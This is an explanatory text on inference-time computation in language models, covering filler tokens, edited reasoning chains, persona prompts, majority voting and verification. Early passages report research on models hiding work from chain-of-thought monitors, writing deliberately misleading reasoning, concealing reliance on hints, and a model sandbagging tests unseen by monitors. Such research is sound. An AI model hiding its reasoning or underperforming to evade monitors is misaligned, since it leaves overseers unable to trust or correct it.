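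The gains from filler thus come from both parallel work and changed context, in proportions that vary with the model and the task. It is also unclear whether only the largest models benefit. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains in models of several sizes, with smaller ones benefiting more. Baherwani and colleagues call the effect of filler small compared with that of ordinary written reasoning on the same problems, which suggests that much of the benefit of written reasoning comes from stored results, a more helpful context, or both.

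### Changing the chain to see whether the answer follows

An experimenter can separate storage from context by changing a number in a chain while keeping its style. Suppose the experimenter changes 2,082 to 2,092 in the multiplication and lets the network continue. If the network writes 29,852, it used the written number. If it writes 29,842, it either worked out the product itself or corrected the mistake. The experimenter can also cut the chain short and ask for an answer, or have the network rewrite the second line many times and check whether the answer changes with it.

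Such tests matter because a chain may merely justify an answer that the network has already reached. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a bias planted in the prompt's examples and give plausible reasoning that didn't mention it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Brauer and colleagues, newer reasoning models also relied on hints they were given and often did not say so. They disclosed the hint less than 20% of the time in some settings and much more often in others. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues could read a model's final answer from its internal vectors long before a reader of the chain could tell what it would be.

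Neither result proves that the written steps had no effect. The hint experiments show that a chain can leave out a cause of the answer, but the steps it includes may still have contributed. An answer that researchers can decode early may change later, or the network may compute its final answer in another way.

Baherwani and colleagues removed and replaced reasoning more directly, in versions of Qwen3-235B they had trained on school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained two questions. The model reasoned about the first, then the second, and only the second answer counted. In one version, training also penalised the model if a monitor found material about the second question in its reasoning about the first. They wanted to see whether the model would learn to hide useful work there.

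The trained model answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly, and 94.4% with its first piece of reasoning deleted. Putting a single random token in place of the deleted text restored full accuracy, so the model needed some text in that position, but not the reasoning itself. In another version, the reward favoured short reasoning about the second question. Deleting the first piece then made no difference, but deleting the second lowered accuracy. The model still relied on its reasoning about the second question, even though training had pushed it to move that work elsewhere.

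They also trained a model on single questions to answer correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead an untrained copy of itself. It learned to state the right answer early, add "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The trained model still gave its first answer, while the untrained copy followed the argument and got the question wrong. Someone who read the chain as an ordinary argument would have misunderstood how the trained model used it.

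How much else a model can do without writing it down depends on the task. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. With counting tokens as filler, its success in spotting odd products rose from 33.5% to 44.5%, and it multiplied as accurately as before. The gain is less impressive because the model could spot an odd product just by checking that both factors ended in an odd digit. The filler brought no significant improvement on two harder conditions, which involved remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

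OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument that long serial computations have to pass through the written tokens. Astra could leave its intentions out of the text, but on a hard enough problem it would still have to write down intermediate results.

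A character's visible reasoning therefore causes its success when the same network fails without the text, still fails when filler replaces it, and changes its answer to match when a written result is changed. Whether the first condition holds depends on the model as much as on the problem. GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing, so it probably does not need the three lines about 347 × 86. A model that often fails at such products without writing may well need them. Characters run on the two models could write the same lines, and a reader could not tell from the text alone which character needed them.

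### When longer chains do not help

If each written step can carry part of a computation, we might expect longer chains to give better answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues compared nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on eight kinds of problem. Five were specially trained to reason at length, and the other four were conventional models that reasoned step by step when asked.

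This training helped much more on some tasks than on others. On 3SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding values for many variables that satisfy all the given conditions, the conventional model GPT-4o solved 13.0% of the problems and the reasoning model o3-mini solved 96.1%. Puzzles like this suit trial and error with written notes. On questions about the relative positions of objects on a map, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 76.8%, slightly below the conventional model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2%. Across the tasks, the improvements shrank as the problems became harder.

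The models that wrote the most did not always do best. On a recent American mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning models wrote more for chemistry and biology than for physics but did worse in those two subjects. Balachandran and colleagues found that an answer that is unusually long for a given model can be a sign that the model is struggling with the question.

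Models write more on questions that are difficult for them, so this last finding does not show that the extra length did harm. Showing harm requires changing the chain while keeping the question the same. The misleading chains from Qwen3-235B are such a case, because the untrained copy gave wrong answers after reading them. Ordinary chains can also cause wrong answers by accident. A wrong partial product stays in the text, where every later pass can read it, so each step that depends on it will also be wrong unless the model corrects the mistake.

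## Choosing a better character versus adding computation

A prompt can change who is speaking, which the experiments on filler and edited chains did not do; they changed only what the model wrote. Putting "You are an experienced cardiologist" before a question about chest pain gives the network a different text to continue, which changes the probability of every token in the reply. Each token still takes one pass, whereas a chain of thought or a panel of personas uses more passes on the question.

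The persona sentence makes the prompt slightly longer, but the model does no work on the question at those added positions, just as it does none at filler placed before a question.

In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of choosing a better character from the effect of adding computation. A model that answers as a maths teacher tends to write out more steps, as teachers do. If its answers improve, the reason may be that the role brought out a more competent character, or that the extra steps gave the model more computation to reach the answer.

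### Better answers with no new ability

In an anecdote from 2022, a user asked an early GPT model a question and got a poor answer. He then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and the same model, with the same weights, gave a good answer. A model that has learned only to predict text continues a question with likely text, and many questions on the internet get mediocre answers. Mentioning a super-smart AI made a good answer the more likely continuation.

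One can write this as a mixture of possible speakers s:

p(y | x) = Σ_s p(s | x) · p(y | x, s),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. This is an idealisation, since the network keeps no list of speakers. Suppose that after a bare question the text continues 70% of the time in the manner of a careless forum poster, who is right 20% of the time, and otherwise in the manner of a textbook, which is right 80% of the time. Accuracy is then 38%. A prompt that raises the textbook's share to 90% brings accuracy to 74%, without a single extra pass.

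Researchers call this elicitation, getting a model to show an ability it already has. A persona prompt changes only p(s | x), so in this example no persona prompt can raise accuracy above the textbook's 80%. Personas might also do less for current assistants than for early GPT models, because training may have already made the textbook manner likely by default. If it is already 90% likely in this example, a perfect persona prompt can add only six points.

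### Expert personas on factual questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested nine open models on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. They tried 162 roles, such as "mother", "boss" and "software engineer", each in several wordings. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with giving the model no role, and some lowered it. Matching the role to the subject, such as using "lawyer" for law questions, added four correct answers per thousand.

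Accuracy was much higher when the researchers used the answer key to pick the best role for each question. They conclude that for each question certain personas can lead to the right answer. But 162 random guesses at a four-option question would also nearly always include a correct one. When the researchers tried to predict the best role without the key, they did little better than picking a role at random, as we would expect if the differences between roles were mostly noise.

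The roles do have some effect of their own. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and dataset. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. Irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered it, even in the largest models.

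More recent work found a clear loss on factual recall. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models with expert descriptions of different lengths. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a model without a persona correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but it miscounted the outcomes when given a maths expert persona. The researchers conjecture that the persona pushes the network towards following instructions at the expense of recall.

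On open-ended tasks that another language model graded out of ten, the same personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues note that the science persona steers the model towards the structured format that the grading model scores more highly, without adding any facts.

### When the expert also writes more

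The best-known positive results come from Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They told the June 2023 version of ChatGPT that it was, for instance, an excellent maths teacher, and included a reply in which it accepted the role. Then they asked the question. The table compares the percentage of correct answers under this method with the percentage after adding "Let's think step by step" without a role, on six of their twelve tests.

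| Task | No role | Step by step | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several names | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 |

On the first three tasks, ChatGPT reasoned in writing when given the role, but without the role it did so only when prompted. The comparison is therefore between a plain assistant that answers almost immediately and a character that works through the problem. On the coin and swapped-object tasks, a plain instruction to reason helped more than the role did, so the role may have contributed nothing beyond prompting the model to reason.

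The last-letter task is less clear, because the role beat the plain instruction by 31 points. Both replies in the paper's one printed example contain reasoning, but the step-by-step reply lists all the last letters on a single line and gets them wrong, while the teacher's reply puts each name on its own line and gets them right. If this example is typical, part of the remaining gain also comes from writing out more steps.

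On the other nine tests, where ChatGPT already reasoned without being asked, the role changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +10.3 points, with a median gain of 2.2. The largest gain was in algebra, and expertise explains little of it. ChatGPT scored 60.2% as a mathematician and 59.8% as a farmer, compared with 53.5% without a role. It scored only 45.3% as a "math rookie", so a role that implies incompetence evidently does lower the score. But the farmer's gain must come from something other than mathematical knowledge, perhaps from the invitation to explain. Kong and colleagues ruled out the length of the prompt as the cause, but not the length of the answer.

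Expert personas do tend to give longer answers. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without expert roles, and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.390 without a role and 4.382 when a program chose a fitting expert for each question. The expert scored higher on depth (3.92 against 3.64) and lower on clarity (4.55 against 4.90), with accuracy about the same. Its replies were also substantially longer, and grading models are known to favour long answers, so some of the gain in depth score may be due to length alone.

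In open-ended work, assigning a role can add expert depth beyond what longer answers explain. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests in which real users had assigned a role and ran each with and without the role on eight models. Expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points on a 100-point scale in four Qwen models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report that the gains remain after controlling for length. If anything, this control is too strict, because a role may add depth by making the model write more.

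This result is about how expert an answer looks to a grading model with a checklist, not whether the answer solves a problem. The personas also made every model worse, by 17 to 30 percentage points, at following explicit constraints that a program could check exactly, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

For reasoning problems, the most careful control for answer length comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), which studied openings rather than personas. The experiment used Olmo-3-7B, an open model, before it had any reinforcement learning. Fixing the first two tokens of its reply, a full stop with two line breaks and the word "Okay", raised its accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. A version with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

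The opening works because of what followed it in the training data, where "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in one stage of training. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage and retrained the model, starting a reply with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37%, compared with 2% when the model was trained on the unedited data. Like a persona, the opening selects the kind of text the model continues. Reinforcement learning partly makes this selection permanent, as it raised the probability that Olmo would begin with the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

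The kind of text it selects is also longer, averaging 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800. Wang and colleagues therefore cut all replies off at the same number of tokens and scored them again. The opening still did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Some other openings produced about twice as much text and did worse than no opening. So the choice of text can matter even when the number of passes is equal, because it determines what the model does in those passes.

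### Crossing persona with reasoning

A cleaner test would ask every question in four ways, with a plain or an expert prompt and with an immediate or a reasoned answer. In the immediate conditions the model may write only the answer. In the reasoned conditions both speakers get the same number of tokens, and the plain prompt contains a neutral sentence as long as the persona. The experimenter picks the role beforehand. With invented scores, the main patterns would look like this:

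| Plain, immediate | Expert, immediate | Plain, reasoned | Expert, reasoned | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | The role brings out a better answerer, with or without reasoning |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | Only the added computation helps |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 | The role improves the written reasoning |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | Reasoning already brings out what the role would |

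In the second row, the role has no effect. An experimenter who compared only the first score with the last would still credit it with 20 points. This comparison occurs when a role makes a model that had been answering without reasoning start to reason. The interpretation of the third row depends on the token limit. If the ten-point advantage appears only when both speakers may write as much as they like, it comes from longer output.

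Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, come closest to this design. They compared plain, step-by-step and role-plus-step-by-step prompts on 20 models and seven benchmarks, and for six of the models and three benchmarks they also tried the role alone. Averaging their published scores over those six models gives:

| Benchmark | Plain | Step by step | Role | Role and step by step |
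|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 61.5 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 72.4 | 65.7 | 71.7 | 66.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 67.0 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 70.7 |

The role changed scores by −0.7 to 2.8 points without the step-by-step instruction and by 0.3 to 3.9 points with it. These small gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers reported results for the best role and the best position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. The effect also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. In algebra, the role alone raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.6 points and the other five models' scores by 0.9 on average.

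Their plain prompt also did not forbid reasoning. The step-by-step instruction did not improve algebra results, perhaps because the models were already writing out their work. The columns therefore compare four wordings, which may all lead to nearly the same number of passes.

Some of the larger effects may reflect how models format their answers rather than their ability. Khan and colleagues' biggest gain was 44 points, for Gemma 3 12B in algebra, from 23% with the step-by-step instruction to 67% with a role added. The 23% is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet the same model solved over 85% of the school mathematics problems with either prompt. When Gemma 2 9B answered as a poet, it scored 4%, far below guessing. The scoring program took the first token that fitted the answer format as the model's choice, so it could mark a correct reply wrong if the reply was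 in verse or discussed option A before settling on C. A persona could therefore raise the algebra score just by making the model state its answer in the expected form.

None of these 20 models had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, but Hu and colleagues included two that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. Every persona improved those two models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, even when its expertise didn't match the question. A matching expert did slightly worse than a random one. The researchers attribute the gains to the longer prompt, which they think strengthens the chain of reasoning. If they are right, a paragraph of neutral text should help these models as much as an expert persona does.

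## Sampling many answers and taking a vote

A persona prompt selects a speaker before the model answers. With repeated sampling, the model answers the same prompt many times, and a program chooses among the answers afterwards. Because the generation loop draws tokens at random, one prompt leads to different chains of thought and often to different answers. The simplest way to choose is to count votes.

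### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method and called it self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason in writing before it answers.
2. Sample several replies to the same prompt, none of which can read the others.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply, ignore the reasoning, and return the most frequent answer.

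The baseline for the vote was a single chain in which the model always took its most probable next token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gained the same 17.9 points, from 60.1% to 78.0%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain.

They also tried to get different answers by varying the prompt. With LaMDA, an older Google model, they put the worked examples in 40 different orders, always took the most probable token, and counted the votes. Accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.2%. A vote over 40 random samples from one prompt reached 27.7%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain did not help, because the model gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities.

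### The arithmetic of independent votes

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ_{m > n/2} C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(n−m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose which m samples are right. With p = 0.6 and five samples, the chance of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. Four right answers add 0.259 and five add 0.078, for a total of 0.683.

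| Samples | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The vote amplifies whichever answer the model is more likely to give. If that answer is wrong, every extra sample makes the result worse.

It is realistic to treat repeated samples on one question as independent, because every reply starts from the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) tested this assumption in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using five separate sessions of 256 samples per problem. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by hardly more than chance would explain.

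But p differs from question to question, so one can't just put a model's average accuracy into the formula. A model that scores 60% on a test of two-option questions may be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Taking a vote of eleven answers raises accuracy to nearly 100% on the first half and lowers it to 8% on the second. The average falls from 60% to 54%, although the formula gives 75% for p = 0.6. Personas that run on the same weights also tend to find the same questions hard, which limits what their votes can add.

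### How an answer with few votes can win

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Out of a hundred samples, about 30 will give the right answer and about 10 will give each wrong one. The right answer loses fewer than one in a hundred such votes.

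*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that if the right answer is the most likely one, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. The guarantee applies above K/Δ² samples, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the difference in probability between the two most likely answers. In the example, this comes to 200 samples, so the guarantee is conservative.

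Much of the benefit of voting comes from errors being scattered across different answers. Bay and Yearick analysed samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, while the vote was right on 45% of the problems. More than half of the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems the vote got right were ones that the model usually got wrong.

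How much errors scatter depends on the task. Choi and colleagues sampled five answers per question from each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and took a vote. On arithmetic, the vote raised Qwen2.5-7B from 81.4% to 99.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 73.2% to 89.0%. The gains were smaller on professional medicine questions, from 78.7% to 79.4% for Qwen and from 74.4% to 82.0% for Llama. One plausible reason is that slips in arithmetic produce many different wrong numbers, while a mistaken belief about a drug leads to the same wrong option each time.

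### Where the gain stops

If the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, the vote's accuracy falls from 30% towards zero as the number of samples grows. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens by drawing 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, the vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

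Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points, while a question that a model gets right only 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points. These rates may not hold for stronger models, because neither model had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning and Llama started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

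Samples can also agree strongly on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that agreement rose with accuracy on GSM8K. But in Bahuguna's group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%.

If the weights and prompt stay fixed, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, and more samples cannot improve it after that. Bay and Yearick found that accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed after about 64 samples.

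Newer models often gain less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that their gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes declines at high sample counts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows that a small gain can mean that few errors are left to correct. It compares eight models, four of them with reasoning switched on or built in. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. But the reasoning models were already close to 100% accuracy, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

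Two of these models, from the Qwen3 family, can run with or without written reasoning on the same weights. Reasoning made their wrong answers more alike. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%. This makes a vote less useful on the problems that remain difficult, but reasoning also left fewer of them. Across both models and five tests, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

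Researchers still use the vote in 2026, as a baseline for other methods and as a way to combine long chains of reasoning. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues reduce computation by stopping the parallel chains once further votes are unlikely to change the result.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

A vote can return a rare right answer only if the wrong ones are rarer still. Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sample is right, does not have this limit. Programmers know it as pass@k, for k samples. If each independent sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is

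1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is about 0.92. The samples probably include a right answer, but about 47 of the 50 are wrong, so someone or something has to pick out the right one.

Average accuracy is misleading here as well. Llama-3-8B solves problems from the competition set MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) of 96%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses the success rates on individual problems and calculates a coverage of 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

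In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. On 128 problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried choosing an answer from the samples by voting and with a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

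The same gap appears in later work. The table shows the percentage of questions that a single sample answered correctly, the percentage that the system's selected answer got right, and the percentage for which at least one sample was right. The selected answer is the winner of a vote, except for the MATH figure, which comes from the comparison of voting and reward models.

| Model and test | Samples | One sample | Selected answer | Coverage | Source |
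|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77 | 87 | 100 | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 10,000 | 27 | 41 | 98 | Brown and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 | Bay and Yearick |

The gap is narrower for current reasoning models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer in only 43% of cases, so even perfect selection would have left most of the errors.

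Coverage also includes lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues examined 105 of Llama-3-8B's chains that led to right answers on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in over 90%. But they also report that coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, so guessing may explain much of that rise.

### Votes, judges and exact checkers

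Voting works only when software can tell which answers match, as it can with numbers or option letters. Two correct proofs or programs rarely have the same text, so the system needs a way to assess each sample separately.

One way is to ask a language model to judge. Suppose that the judge accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and that the system submits a random accepted answer. Write a = τp for the chance that a sample is right and accepted, and b = f(1 − p) for the chance that it is wrong and accepted. Iyengar shows that with N samples the system submits a right answer with probability

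S(N) = a/(a + b) · (1 − (1 − a − b)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts any answer. It approaches 1 as N grows, so success can never exceed a/(a + b). In the earlier case of p = 0.05, with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the 50 samples include a right answer with probability 0.92, but the system submits one with probability 0.32. More samples do not help. To raise the limit to 90%, the judge would have to accept at most about one wrong answer in 190.

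Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were marked correct by at least six of eight judge models. He finds that a majority vote among the judges lowered the limit on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

An exact checker avoids this problem where one exists. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, so a system can generate thousands of attempts and keep any that passes. Software tests are less strict, but they can still pick out a correct attempt from many. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 times per bug on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public software projects. The share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

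The benchmark uses these same tests to grade answers, but a developer with a new bug might have to write tests first. Tests can also be wrong. For 11.3% of the bugs, the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results on the same code, though leaving those bugs out hardly changed the findings. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions known to be correct.

Running code can also correct a vote when no tests exist. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the same problem, and replaced the winner of the 16-sample vote if at least six programs returned the same answer and it differed from the winner. This corrected 2.6 errors per hundred cases and introduced none. Lowering the threshold to five programs corrected 2.8 and introduced 0.7. Eight more chains of ordinary reasoning almost never changed the vote. The programs may have helped because the interpreter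 did the arithmetic, but the experiment did not isolate this cause. A program can also run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

They also let a second model override the vote. A stronger second model sometimes improved a weaker model's results, but no pair clearly outperformed its stronger model working alone.

### More reliable answers from the same depth

Each sample is an ordinary rollout, so the winning answer is one the same character sometimes gives in a single attempt. Voting changes how often the system returns it. When voting raises Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic score from 81% to 99%, the model is using a method it already had, with fewer slips in the final result.

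Sampling many answers does not increase serial depth either, because the samples run in parallel. If a problem needs a thousand written steps in sequence, forty chains of 300 tokens cannot carry them out, and any right answer must come from a guess or a shortcut.

Experiments by Balachandran and colleagues on the logic puzzle 3SAT are consistent with this. A perfect checker choosing from five attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 13.0% to 35.1%, far below the 96.1% that o3-mini reached in one attempt. The two models differ in training as well as chain length, so depth may not explain the whole difference. On GPQA, five attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 48.1% to 74.2%, close to the best reasoning model's 77.7%. But GPQA has four options per question, and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of hidden ability.

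Splitting a fixed token budget into several samples can lower accuracy. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared one chain of up to 960 tokens with a vote among three chains of up to 320 tokens each. On GSM8K, the vote raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 81.3% to 83.3% but lowered Ministral 3 8B's from 90.7% to 74.7%. They suspect that the sampling temperature was too high for Ministral. The shorter limit may also have cut off its reasoning, since some of its replies contained no usable answer.

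With an exact checker and thousands of samples, it is harder to say that the model already had the ability. Brown and colleagues found that Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. They note that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every text some probability would eventually produce a correct answer to every problem, so success would depend almost entirely on the checker. With a realistic number of samples, the model still matters. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of the same problems with 10,000 samples.

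## Why personas from the same weights make the same mistakes

People who set up a panel of personas hope its members will make different mistakes, so that the right answer wins the vote. This works only if the personas are not usually wrong on the same questions. Yet even repeated samples from a single prompt tend to get the same questions wrong, which seems to contradict Bay and Yearick's finding that such samples are independent.

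### Independent samples, correlated errors

Bay and Yearick's finding is about samples on one fixed question. The model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. On a question from the harder half, its samples are independent in the sense that a second sample is wrong with probability 0.7 whether or not the first one was.

But whoever runs the panel does not know which half a question comes from, and a wrong first answer is evidence that the question is hard. Seven out of eight wrong answers come from the harder half. After one wrong answer, the next sample on the same question is therefore wrong with probability

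7/8 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.625,

compared with 0.4 on a question picked at random. Over the whole test, the errors are correlated because the samples all find the same questions hard. With two possible answers per question, the percentages of right answers are:

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test | Whole test if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
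| 5 | 99.1 | 16.3 | 57.7 | 68.3 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Write p for the model's success rate on a question and p̄ for the average of p over all questions. The correlation between two samples is then

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

In the example, the success rate p is always 0.3 away from its average of 0.6, so its variance is 0.09. Dividing by 0.6 × 0.4 gives ρ = 0.375. If the success rate were the same on every question, ρ would be 0. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, every success rate would be 0 or 1 and ρ would be 1, so a vote would give the same answer as a single sample.

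For two different personas, the covariance of their success rates replaces the variance. Suppose a second persona had the opposite strengths, with a success rate of 30% on the first half of the questions and 90% on the second. A panel with equal numbers of both would average 60% on every question, and a large enough vote would almost always be right. Each persona alone is also right 60% of the time, so the whole gain comes from the two personas finding different questions hard.

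### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians convert ρ into an effective number of votes. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and write v for the variance of a single vote. The share of right votes in a panel of K is an average, whose variance combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances of size ρv:

(K·v + K(K − 1)·ρv) / K² = v · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

For n independent votes, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

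n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.375, five votes count as 5/2.5 = 2 independent ones. As K grows, n approaches 1/ρ, about 2.7 here, so a panel of a thousand counts as fewer than three independent votes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, use this number, n, to extend the guarantee for voting that Choi and colleagues proved. If there are M possible answers and the right one is more likely than the runner-up by Δ, the vote is wrong with probability at most M/(nΔ²). Since n cannot exceed 1/ρ, this bound never falls below Mρ/Δ². In the example, that minimum is 18.75, so the bound is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

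The effective number measures the noise in the vote share, not the accuracy of the vote. Suppose instead that a model is right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and never right on the rest. Its average is again 60% and ρ is again 0.375, so five votes again count as two. But a vote of five is now right 71.7% of the time, and with unlimited votes the figure rises to 80%, because the model is right more often than not on most questions. A high ρ means that extra votes soon stop adding information. Whether the vote beats a single sample depends on how many questions the model usually gets right.

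### What the members of a panel share

Personas on one network share all of its weights. If the training data lacked a fact or contained a popular mistake about it, a cardiologist persona and a statistician persona have the same gap or make the same mistake. The personas usually also get the same documents in the prompt, and discussion cannot supply a document that none of them received.

A thesis by Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, has examples of both kinds of shared error. Prediction markets pay out according to whether some event happened, and Kota had three models from different companies decide this for 1,189 past questions, using the same search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in a particular season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources the models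 read mentioned him, and all three answered no.

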